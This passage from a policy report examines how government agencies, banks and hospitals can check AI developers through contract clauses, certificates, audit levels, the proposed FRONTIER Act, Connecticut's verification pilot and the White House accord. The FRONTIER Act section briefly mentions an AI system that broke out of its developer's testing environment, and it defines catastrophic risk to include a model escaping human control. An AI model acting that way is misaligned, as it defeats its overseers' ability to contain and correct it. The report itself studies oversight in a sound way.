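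According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause applies only if the model is a "material feature" of the purchase and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. A contractor that uses a chatbot for its own back-office work is exempt. The final rule drops the four role definitions and their flow-down clauses, although the text still mentions the roles. Instead, the contractor must pass terms on to any subcontractor that designs, develops, deploys or operates the AI, to the extent that it handles government data.

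The duty to vet suppliers narrowed in the same way. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that contractors must make best efforts to conduct due diligence on subcontractors, but only companies that process, transmit or handle government data count as subcontractors.

The Interior Department's software firm has to vet a developer if it sends prompts to the developer's own servers, because the developer then handles government data. If the firm instead downloads the same developer's published weights and runs them itself, the developer never handles the data, so the duty to vet appears not to apply, even though the model and the care with which the developer tested it are the same. The GDPR has a similar gap because both rules were designed to protect data.

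Will (2026) notes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors needn't pass the foreign-control terms on to makers of fully open models, who publish their code and training data as well as their weights. The exception doesn't cover open-weight models whose makers publish only the weights.

According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), a contractor can use attestations and existing FedRAMP, audit or certification documents as evidence that it has checked that a subcontractor can handle government data properly.

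### Only a few terms concern the model's safety

Data protection takes up most of the clause. The March draft has long passages on who owns the government's data, which staff may see it, where suppliers may store it and how they must delete it. That draft does not require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities or to protect its model weights against theft.

A few terms come closer to covering the developer's safety practices. The final clause requires the contractor to tell the government within seven days of a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails, makes its output more biased or degrades its performance. The government may also run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors", and can suspend use of the model at any time.

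The notice could be valuable, since outsiders rarely hear when a developer loosens a safeguard. But a contractor that only integrates the model depends on the developer to tell it about the change. Letson and colleagues discussed the June draft, which had the same deadline. They observed that model updates that subtly shift performance are common, so contractors and developers would need a way to detect and report them quickly.

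Testing gives the government evidence that doesn't depend on the seller, though like Microsoft's safety evaluations it covers only the model's answers. The June draft let the government keep its test methods secret unless it ended a contract over bias. ACT objected that companies would have no way to know whether their models were performing as expected, though it accepted that publishing specific tests would encourage companies to build models just to pass them. It suggested disclosing a general description of the tests when the parties sign the contract.

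The word "ideological" drew the most criticism. An executive order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", meaning they are truthful and politically neutral. The June draft would have made contractors guarantee both. The final text calls for "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, still worried that officials could use "unsolicited ideological content" as grounds to reject a company whose views they disliked.

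### What the budget office tells agencies to obtain

The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets purchasing policy for the executive branch, and its instructions rank above GSA's clause. Three of its memoranda matter most to an agency buying AI.

- M-25-21, from April 2025, governs how agencies use AI. Before an agency uses a "high-impact" system, such as one that helps decide who receives a benefit, it must test the system and write an impact assessment. If it can't bring the risks down far enough, it must stop using the system.
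- M-25-22, from the same month, governs buying. Contracts must settle who owns the data, stop sellers from training their commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and make it possible to switch suppliers. They must also secure the information that the agency needs to comply with M-25-21.
- M-26-04, from December 2025, puts the order on unbiased AI into practice. Agencies buying a language model must obtain its acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. They can ask for more, such as evaluation results and details of how the developer trained the model.

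An official who follows these instructions will have more documents about the model than most private customers do. A good model card may describe tests for dangerous capabilities. However, each agency decides whether the answers are good enough, and under M-26-04 the documents are mainly meant to show that a model is truthful and neutral.

### Grok met the formal conditions

Federal purchases of Grok showed how much discretion these instructions leave agencies. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks on the social network X. Within days, the Pentagon announced a contract worth up to $200 million with Grok's developer, xAI, alongside similar contracts with three rivals. In September, GSA agreed to offer every agency 18 months of Grok for 42 cents.

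In August, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other organisations had asked the budget office to bar Grok. They argued that a chatbot with this record could not meet the requirement in the president's order to be truthful and neutral, and that agencies should not use AI whose serious risks they couldn't control. The groups renewed their demand in early 2026, after Grok produced sexualised images of real women and of children at users' request.

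GSA defended its agreement by saying that wide access to advanced models would make government more efficient and help the United States win the AI race. xAI had apologised for the July posts and blamed faulty instructions in the code behind the bot on X, not the underlying model. After the later scandal, xAI restricted editing images of real people.

xAI's explanation of the July posts is a fair answer if an agency is checking the product, because the agency would be buying access to the model with its own instructions and could test that combination. The explanation is less reassuring if the agency is checking the developer, since it means that xAI released a harmful change to millions of people without catching it. The budget office's instructions don't clearly specify whether officials should check the product or the developer, and they don't name a standard that xAI could have failed.

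### A buyer can also push against safety limits

In a 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, objected to the developer's safety restrictions. It wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human, and that surveillance law has not kept up with AI. The department replied that it had no plans for either use, that the law already limited what it could do, and that a supplier should not have a veto over military decisions.

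On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said his department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The label is meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage or spy on government systems. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

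GSA's March draft, published a week after the president's order, included a broader version of the Pentagon's demand. It would have barred AI systems from refusing requests because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies". Developers would not have had to retrain their models, so the draft would presumably have allowed refusals trained into a model but not those imposed through a company's terms of use. It would also have required contractors to warn the government if safety guardrails became weaker.

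Lawyers disagree about whether GSA removed this rule in June. Pullin and colleagues reported that it had, whereas Letson and colleagues listed the rule among the provisions that were largely unchanged. Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) also treated the rule as still present, and said it was meant to let the government get what it pays for without interference from a vendor's commercial or political calculations. Neither Will nor MeriTalk mentions such a rule when describing the final clause, which suggests that it is gone.

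Buyers can refuse a purchase to get fewer safeguards as easily as to get more. This is a difficulty for buyers' checks even if the Pentagon was right about who should control the armed forces. ACT supported Anthropic in court, and in August it cited the dispute as evidence that officials might end contracts arbitrarily. A standard written by someone other than the buyer would reduce that danger, but the country's largest buyer is the government, which also writes standards.

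### Banks must look into their suppliers

No general federal law requires private companies to check an AI developer, but bank supervisors press banks to check all their suppliers. In June 2023 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance on third-party relationships. It covers every stage from planning and choosing a supplier to ending the contract.

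Before signing a contract, a bank should consider the supplier's finances, experience, information security, ability to keep operating in a crisis and reliance on subcontractors. It should check more thoroughly when the supplier supports a critical activity, such as processing payments. If the supplier won't provide enough information, the bank should look for other evidence or extra safeguards, and may have to choose another supplier. Banks can vet a supplier together, but each remains responsible for its own decision.

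The guidance doesn't have the force of law, but examiners can still criticise a bank for managing its suppliers unsafely, and the consequences can include formal orders.

If a bank bought a customer-service chatbot from an integrator, it would have good reason to ask which developer's model the chatbot used and what would happen if that developer failed. Those questions go further up the supply chain than GSA's final clause. But the guidance covers harm to the bank and its customers, not to the wider public.

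### Hospitals must look for discrimination in clinical tools

Hospitals have narrower duties, but these are binding. Under 45 CFR 92.210, part of a 2024 rule against discrimination in health care, organisations that receive federal health funding must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their "patient care decision support tools" use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. Both duties have applied since May 2025.

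The rule covers AI and also simple formulas, such as a kidney-function equation that adjusted results for Black patients, which could delay their referral for a transplant. An AI scribe that only drafts notes probably falls outside the rule, but one that also suggests a diagnosis would be covered because it supports a clinical decision.

The health department said that, when deciding whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, it might consider the hospital's size and resources, whether the hospital used the tool as its developer intended, what information the developer supplied, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools. A large teaching hospital would therefore have to do more than a rural clinic. A hospital that never asked its supplier which inputs the tool uses would struggle to show that it had made a reasonable effort, but no hospital or clinic has to examine the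 model's internal workings.

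## Certificates and audits that a buyer could rely on

A clinic with no duty to inspect a model would probably lack the staff to do it anyway. It can still ask whether someone competent has inspected the model and what they examined. AI companies already show customers certificates and reports from outside firms, but what those firms examined varies a great deal.

### Certificates that AI companies already hold

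The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. This management-system standard covers how a company runs its AI work and does not set a score that a model must reach. The company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and wider effects of its systems, keep records and correct its mistakes. A certification body, which the company chooses and pays, reads the records and interviews staff. The certificate lasts three years, with a lighter audit each year in between. Customers normally see the certificate and the description of what it covers, but not the auditor's report.

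Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. Amazon had announced its own two months earlier, for a group of cloud services that includes Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. A hospital that buys a model through Bedrock can infer from Amazon's certificate that Amazon manages its own AI services in an orderly way, but it can't infer anything about the company that trained the model.

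A certified company must consider how its AI could harm people and societies, so its risk assessment may well include weapons and cyberattacks. But the company decides how much risk is acceptable, and the standard does not prescribe any test for dangerous capabilities, so two developers that accept very different levels of risk could both be certified.

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's assessment of a company's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It always covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its data processing. In a Type 1 report, the accountants judge whether the controls were well designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. The report has no expiry date, but customers generally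 want one from the past year. They usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read it, and can then see each test and any failures the accountants found.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have SOC 2 Type 2 reports that cover their APIs and business products. A buyer can learn from these reports whether the company controls who gets into the systems that handle customers' data. A report is evidence about protection against theft of model weights only if its scope includes the computers that store the weights, which the buyer has to check in the system description. SOC 2 doesn't cover what the model might help someone do.

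ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control for ensuring that suppliers' products fit a company's approach to responsible AI, but the company can omit the control if it gives a reason. The SOC 2 criteria call for a company to manage the risks from its vendors, but its report may exclude the vendors' own controls. An integrator's clean SOC 2 report may therefore leave out both the cloud and the model that its product runs on.

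AIUC-1 is a newer, narrower certificate for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as issuing refunds or booking appointments. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched it in 2025. The company also arranges insurance for agents, so it has a commercial reason to care whether the certified ones fail. An accredited auditor reviews the seller's policies and safeguards, and testers attack the agent. The certificate lasts a year, with repeat tests every quarter. Early holders include ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents.

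Of the three, AIUC-1 comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk, because it requires safeguards against using the agent for cyberattacks or for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also requires the seller to vet the company that supplies the underlying model, mainly on security and data handling, so a private standard already imposes a small version of the buyer's check on integrators. However, the auditor examines the agent and its seller, not the model's developer. A hospital could infer that the agent resisted the attacks the testers tried, but not that the developer tests its next model carefully.

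The American agencies that treat compliance with SOC 2 and ISO standards as a sign of a decently run supplier are being reasonable. But compliance with those standards, or with AIUC-1, cannot show whether a developer's precautions against catastrophe are good enough.

### A sound product can come from a careless company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for filling that gap, which is to have outside auditors examine the developers of "frontier" systems, meaning general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available. Some of the paper's nearly fifty contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or promote independent verification, so they could gain if audits spread, but they also know from experience how much developers currently let outsiders see.

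Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can be right about one model and still mislead people about the company behind it. They describe four ways this could happen:

- The auditor examines the best-behaved system. A developer also has research models, early versions for partners and custom versions for particular customers, any of which may be riskier than the public product.
- The system changes after the audit. Even with the same model, a new tool or a looser filter can make harmful use easier, and a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.
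- Safe parts combine into an unsafe whole. A model that refuses a harmful request in an ordinary chat may still contribute to the same harm when software links many of its actions together.
- The developer protects the product better than its own secrets. It may guard its API well but leave the model's weights exposed to theft. At least two frontier developers have already had AI research secrets stolen.

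A hospital that relied on a SOC 2 report for an API could easily make the last mistake. To prevent this, the paper proposes auditing the AI company as a whole, including its models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

### Four levels of assurance

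Audits of a whole company vary in depth, so a reader needs to know how deep a given audit went. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit gives. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's word. The costs below are very rough estimates, and the dates are forecasts made in January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust | Duration and cost | Feasible |
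|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through an API, plus some internal information | Most of the company's statements | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some internals of key systems, testing logs, safety documents and staff across several teams | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Months; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
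| AAL-3, high | Every model, record and decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips and surprise inspections by separate teams | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied cryptography | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

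An AAL-1 auditor might report that in three weeks of testing it found "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". A buyer could infer that outsiders looked for this ability with standard methods and didn't find it, though a cleverer way of prompting the model might still reveal it. The buyer couldn't infer that the company follows its own safety policies, because at this level the auditor largely accepts what the company tells it.

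An AAL-2 auditor checks more of this directly. It repeats a sample of the company's own tests to see whether staff ran them as described, and compares the written policy for releasing a model with records of what staff did. It also confirms that the model it examined is the one customers are using. These steps can expose sloppiness and selective reporting, though a company that lied skilfully might still deceive the auditor.

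The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI because evaluators can already do it, and a few early assessments have reached that level. It recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, perhaps defined as those that released a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. Their systems pose the largest risks, so an auditor's mistake would do more harm and a deeper audit is easier to justify. AAL-2 also covers the company, whereas AAL-1 mostly describes one system. Auditors and developers still needed agreed methods and better ways to protect trade secrets before AAL-2 could become routine.

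The higher levels depend on technology that isn't ready. An AAL-3 auditor would have to track a developer's computing power well enough to notice a large training run that the developer hadn't disclosed. AAL-4, which is meant for situations as tense as an arms-control treaty between the United States and China, would need hardware attestation, a cryptographic proof of what software a chip is running. The auditor would also destroy some chips to look for tampering. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute took part in trials of one tool for letting outsiders test a model without either side exposing its secrets, but the trials covered only small systems that no customer used.

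Under the proposal, the full report would go to the developer's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version that states the level, the scope and the assumptions behind the findings. The findings would lapse once those assumptions stopped being true, so a buyer would have to recheck the report after a major update rather than rely on an old certificate.

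A hospital would never commission an audit at these prices, but it could ask to see the result of one. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest ones for uses such as health and defence. The hospital could then check that an audit of the right level existed, without judging the model itself.

### The FRONTIER Act would make audits compulsory for the largest developers

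American developers have no general federal duty to undergo such audits. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, would create one. In the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), co-sponsor Erin Houchin pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. An audit of only the products on sale could easily miss such an accident.

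The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. It sets two size thresholds for their developers, and a company must meet both financial conditions over the preceding 36 months:

- A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

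A laboratory that spent billions on training but earned almost nothing would fall outside both categories. That might be reasonable for a company with no customers, although someone could still steal its model.

Every large developer would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk of an incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers incidents in which the model helps with weapons, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control. The framework would have to explain how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, decides on releases and protects its model weights. The Commerce Department would set the framework's minimum requirements.

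The developer would hire an independent auditor once a year to determine whether it had substantially complied with its own framework. The auditor could see unredacted records and interview staff, although the developer could require the auditor to read sensitive papers on site and could restrict note-taking. The report would list important departures from the framework and assess whether senior staff had the authority to carry it out. A buyer could infer from a clean report that the developer does roughly what it promises. Whether the promises go far enough would depend on the government's minimum requirements.

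Each very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess AI developers. The IVO would judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate, including those for models that only the developer's staff use. It would report at least every six months and recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to explain what it was doing about them.

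Precautions count as "adequate" here if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Two competent assessors could disagree widely about this, because the chance of a disaster and the value of a new model are both hard to estimate. An IVO would propose its own methods when it applied for a licence, and the department would have to approve them. A favourable report would mean that a licensed expert had judged the precautions adequate, which is more than any certificate now on offer provides, but the risk could still be large.

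### What the public would see after redaction

For both kinds of audit, developers would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The U.S. House bill allows an IVO report to omit trade secrets, personal information and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It also allows the developer to withhold its "risk-prevention mechanisms".

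That last exception could cover much of what a careful buyer wants to read. If an IVO wrote that a filter against weapons questions failed in a particular way, publishing the details would help attackers, so there is a good case for removing them. But a buyer would then have only the summary to tell a minor weakness from a serious one. The developer would have to describe and justify each omission. The Commerce Department, the US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction in an IVO report as too broad. The bill gives buyers no such right, and they couldn't get the report through a freedom-of-information request either.

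If an IVO concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to notify the developer and the department within seven days, but it might not have to tell the public. The duty to publish covers the regular reports and doesn't mention supplementary reports like this one. A hospital might go on relying on a favourable report from March that the IVO had withdrawn in April, and learn of the change only from the next regular report.

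The bill would also create a public list of large developers that had filed a disclosure statement. A buyer could quickly look up a developer on it, but the statement contains names, addresses, owners and contacts, and no audit results. Adding the date and outcome of each developer's latest audit would make the list far more useful to buyers, if the department could find a fair way to summarise the outcome.

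A buyer is unlikely to read one of these reports before 2028, because the bill hasn't passed and developers would have a year from enactment to hire their first compliance auditors. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a vote in December. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites reporting by Politico. The new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

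### Connecticut will let verifiers define acceptable risk

Connecticut's legislature has approved a smaller pilot that is voluntary for developers. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the state's consumer protection department will approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to verify AI models. The provision takes effect on 1 October 2027, and the pilot ends on 31 March 2031.

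Each applicant must name the harms it wants to prevent, propose an acceptable level of risk and explain how it will measure that level. One IVO might focus on chatbots that encourage self-harm, and another on leaks of personal data. "Verified" could therefore mean five different things, so a buyer would have to read the scope of each verification. Catastrophic risk would be covered only if an IVO chose to include it and the state agreed.

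The act requires the IVO to have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change, such as new training data or a new use, and for suspending the verification if necessary. It sets no fixed lifetime for a verification. Developers that take part must do so in a way that is transparent to the public, but the act doesn't specify what they have to publish.

Verification mainly benefits a developer in court. If someone sues over an injury or property damage caused by a model, the court may hear evidence that an independent verification organization (IVO) had verified it, but only if the harm falls within the verification's approved scope. For example, the developer of a medical chatbot verified only for privacy couldn't use that verification to defend against a lawsuit from a patient harmed by bad advice.

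A developer also loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO in a material way or ignored a correction that the IVO required. Evidence of verification is inadmissible when the state brings an enforcement case. In a private case, the act only lets the court consider it, so a verified developer can still lose. The act doesn't say that only developers may offer the evidence, so a hospital sued over a verified model might try to use it too.

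The state will evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, with a report to legislators due a month later. According to a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), the evaluation must also recommend any useful legislation on mutual recognition between Connecticut's scheme and those of other states. Mutual recognition would matter to buyers because few developers would want a separate verification for every state.

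### The White House accord promises auditors by the end of December

The quickest route to an outside audit is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI safety. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Companies are to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an external auditor or evaluator to check it too, and have an independent board committee read the reports.

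The companies met administration officials on 3 December to agree on dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives 31 December 2026 as the deadline for hiring the auditor. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by then too. The auditors, whom Reuters does not name, may therefore start work before there is an agreed minimum to audit against.

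The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a method of testing, as Business Standard notes, although the companies are to meet regularly to develop standards. One company could hire a team to spend months inside its laboratories while another bought a brief review, and both could say they had complied. The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and the published descriptions of the accord mention no duty to show them to customers. In January a hospital may be able to confirm that OpenAI has an auditor without learning what the auditor found.

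Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after recent disclosures of hacking incidents. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the same university, thought the accord tried to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

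The accord could still help buyers. Once six companies have auditors, a large customer can ask each company for its audit's scope and a summary of the findings, and a refusal from one would stand out if the others agreed. But Microsoft and Amazon, from which many buyers get their models, haven't signed it.

### Developers choose and pay their auditors

An auditor that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to be lenient. The developer can hire someone else next year, and other developers may hear that the auditor is difficult. Without lying, the auditor could accept a narrow scope, skip an awkward interview or describe a serious weakness in mild words. A buyer who saw only the summary would have trouble detecting any of this.

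This objection applies to some degree to all the arrangements above. Companies pay for their ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports, and each signatory to the accord must find its own auditor. The FRONTIER Act would let large developers choose and pay their own auditors, but it would forbid either side to have a financial interest in the other and would ban payments that depend on the result. These rules would prevent the most blatant deals, but an auditor could still hope to be hired again.

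Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties to developers and work under standard terms, which would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between an auditor and a developer would have to wait before starting the new job. From AAL-2 upwards, auditors would need to be officially accredited as competent and have enough sources of income that they could afford to lose a client. The paper also recommends a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the accountants of companies listed on American stock exchanges.

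At AAL-3, the paper also requires that someone other than the developer pay for the audit. That leaves developers paying at the two levels that are feasible soonest. The paper recommends urgently exploring other ways to pay for audits. An insurer could pay, for example, since it would bear part of the cost of a disaster. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that exploring these alternatives would be worthwhile.

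Supporters of IVOs put more faith in competition and the threat of losing a licence. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the IVO model, argues that the government should license rival verifiers, let them improve their methods and revoke the licence of any whose work proves unreliable. Methods could then change faster than Congress can rewrite a law. But developers are the customers in that market, so a lenient verifier might win business for years before anything went wrong. Catastrophes are rare, so a verifier's clean record might only reflect luck.

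The U.S. House of Representatives bill includes ways to catch bad verifiers before a disaster exposes them. The Commerce Department could order a fresh assessment at any time to see whether an IVO's findings held up. The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO lost its independence, used obsolete methods or departed seriously from its approved plan. The IVO would send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, would report every year on how independent IVOs were from the industry.

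However, the bill would weaken another incentive by protecting IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they had assessed, unless wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Few firms would take the work if one disaster could bankrupt them, so some protection is probably necessary. But a buyer that lost money in such a disaster after relying on a careless report would have no claim against the IVO that wrote it.

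Congress could also change who pays for the audits. The bill already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them. A similar fee could fund the audits, and the department could assign an auditor to each developer.

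## How a buyer's check would work, step by step

Whoever pays the auditor, the buyer still has to act on the result. In this example, a regional bank wants a language model to draft replies to customers' complaints. Its programmers will write the software, so the bank needs only model access. Three sellers offer what appears to be the same model: the developer, a large cloud provider, and a reseller that charges less than either. The bank assigns the check to an engineer from the software team and a supplier-risk officer who usually vets payment processors.

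A buyer can do most of the seven steps with existing documents. No one offers a certificate for precautions against catastrophe, so the buyer has to use security reports instead. The buyer can also ask whether the developer will share anything from the audits that six companies have promised the White House.

### Step 1: identify the developer and the model version

The officer and the engineer start by using the three offers and the technical documentation to write one line for the file, stating who trained the model, which version it is, who sells it and where it runs. The later steps depend on this line, because a certificate for last year's version or another company's data centre is weak evidence about what the bank is buying.

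The version is easy to get wrong. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that companies typically offer "version-pinned" endpoints. An endpoint is the address where software sends its requests, and pinning indicates that the model there will stay the same. If the engineer instead picks a general name that always points to the newest release, the bank could be using a different model next month without changing its own code.

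This step is most likely to fail with a cheap reseller. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to pass requests on to well-known models. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals who gave no transparent information about their identity ran 15 of them, only one had a valid company registration, and four have since closed.

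The researchers' criteria for recognising a shadow API would work well as a checklist for the officer. A documented seller explains publicly how requests reach the developer, is a company the officer can look up, publishes its terms and sends proper invoices. A shadow seller typically issues its own credits, takes payment through someone's personal account and serves countries where the developer doesn't do business. The bank could rule out a shadow seller in an afternoon, before running any tests on the model.

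### Step 2: confirm the certificate

The officer must now check that the certificate, probably a PDF from the developer's website, is genuine, current, issued by an accredited body and relevant to this service. The first three checks are clerical. The officer looks up the certificate with the certifier instead of trusting the PDF, notes the expiry date, and confirms that the national accreditation body recognises the certifier. The bank has no particular reason to think an unaccredited certifier is competent, even if it is honest. For a SOC 2 report, the officer instead checks the period it covers and whether the accounting firm is licensed.

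To judge whether the certificate is relevant, the officer compares the services, companies and locations it lists with the line from step 1. If the bank buys through the cloud provider, the certificate on the sales page may leave out the developer, as Amazon's does.

New features may also fall outside the audit. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI warned that beta services had not gone through the same security measures and auditing as its other services. A programmer at the bank could therefore switch on a preview feature and take the bank outside the audited service without the officer knowing. This step should produce a yes or no for each feature the bank plans to use, with the rest switched off.

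### Step 3: read the report

The audit report behind a one-page certificate can be long. Under the same agreement, OpenAI would send a customer its latest audit reports on written request, at most once a year. The reports were confidential, so the bank could show them to a consultant who needed to see them, but not to another bank, which would have to request and read its own copy.

The officer first looks for the chosen service in the system description, where the company sets out what the auditor examined, and then checks which dates the audit covered. If the auditor tested controls from January to December and the developer released the bank's version of the model the following April, the report covers the developer but not that version.

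The officer should next look at the exceptions, which are tests that a control failed. Suppose the auditor picked 25 former employees and found that two could still log in. This is trivial if they could reach only the staff canteen menu and serious if they could reach customers' prompts, so the officer should ask the developer what they could reach and whether it has closed the accounts.

The report also lists controls that the auditor assumes customers will provide. The bank might have to remove the accounts of staff who leave, protect the keys that give access to the model and limit what staff send to it. A clean report won't protect the bank if it neglects these controls. The developer's terms can add to the list. For example, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for overseeing its agents (features that carry out tasks on a customer's behalf) and for the agents' actions.

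The officer should finish with a note on scope, some questions for the developer and a list of jobs for the bank. The jobs are the easiest to overlook, because the officer reads the report but someone in another department has to do them.

### Step 4: compare the report with the developer's promises and record

Many developers already publish a safety framework of the kind the FRONTIER Act would require. The officer reads this framework and any published test results for the bank's version, and searches for incidents.

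The officer and the engineer couldn't judge whether a test of a model's ability to help with biological weapons was any good, but they could notice if the developer had promised in its framework to run tests before every major release and published none for this one. They could also ask whether the developer's own rules should have prevented an incident.

For example, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that Grok had three incidents on X in 2025 after rogue employees or faulty updates altered its instructions. A buyer doesn't need AI expertise to ask xAI who now has to approve such a change, and a bank asks the same sort of question about its own payment systems.

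However, a search for incidents can unfairly favour secretive companies. Chauvin and colleagues also describe faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks, at worst affecting 16% of requests to one model. An officer can easily find these faults because Anthropic published an account of them. A developer that kept quiet about the same problem would have a cleaner record. To reduce this bias, the officer could ask every candidate for a list of serious incidents in the past year, and be wary of a large developer that reports none.

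This step produces a page of mismatches and unanswered questions. The bank can try to settle some of them in the contract.

### Step 5: write the contract

A regional bank will mostly be offered the developer's standard terms. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) compared the terms of five developers and found that all five sold their services "as is", with no warranty of quality or accuracy. Anthropic still sold its services this way under its *Commercial Terms of Service* as of late November 2026. OpenAI replaced its May 2025 agreement on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' terms, so a customer should compare the older wording with the version it signs.

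An audit right would let the bank, or someone it hires, examine the developer. Anthropic's main terms contain no such right, although a separate addendum deals with personal data. OpenAI's data addendum, in force since January 2026, allows an audit at most once a year and at the customer's expense. The audit covers only how OpenAI processes the customer's data, and OpenAI may provide a summary of an existing report instead. The bank couldn't use it to check how OpenAI tests its models for weapons risks or secures their weights.

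Developers ask for more than this when they check their own customers and suppliers. Anthropic's customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including about who they are and how they use the service. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) require suppliers to review their security programmes at least once a year, and sooner after a security incident. A small bank is unlikely to win a right to send inspectors, but it could reasonably ask for the scope and summary of every outside safety audit. The developer would already have these, so sharing them would take little effort.

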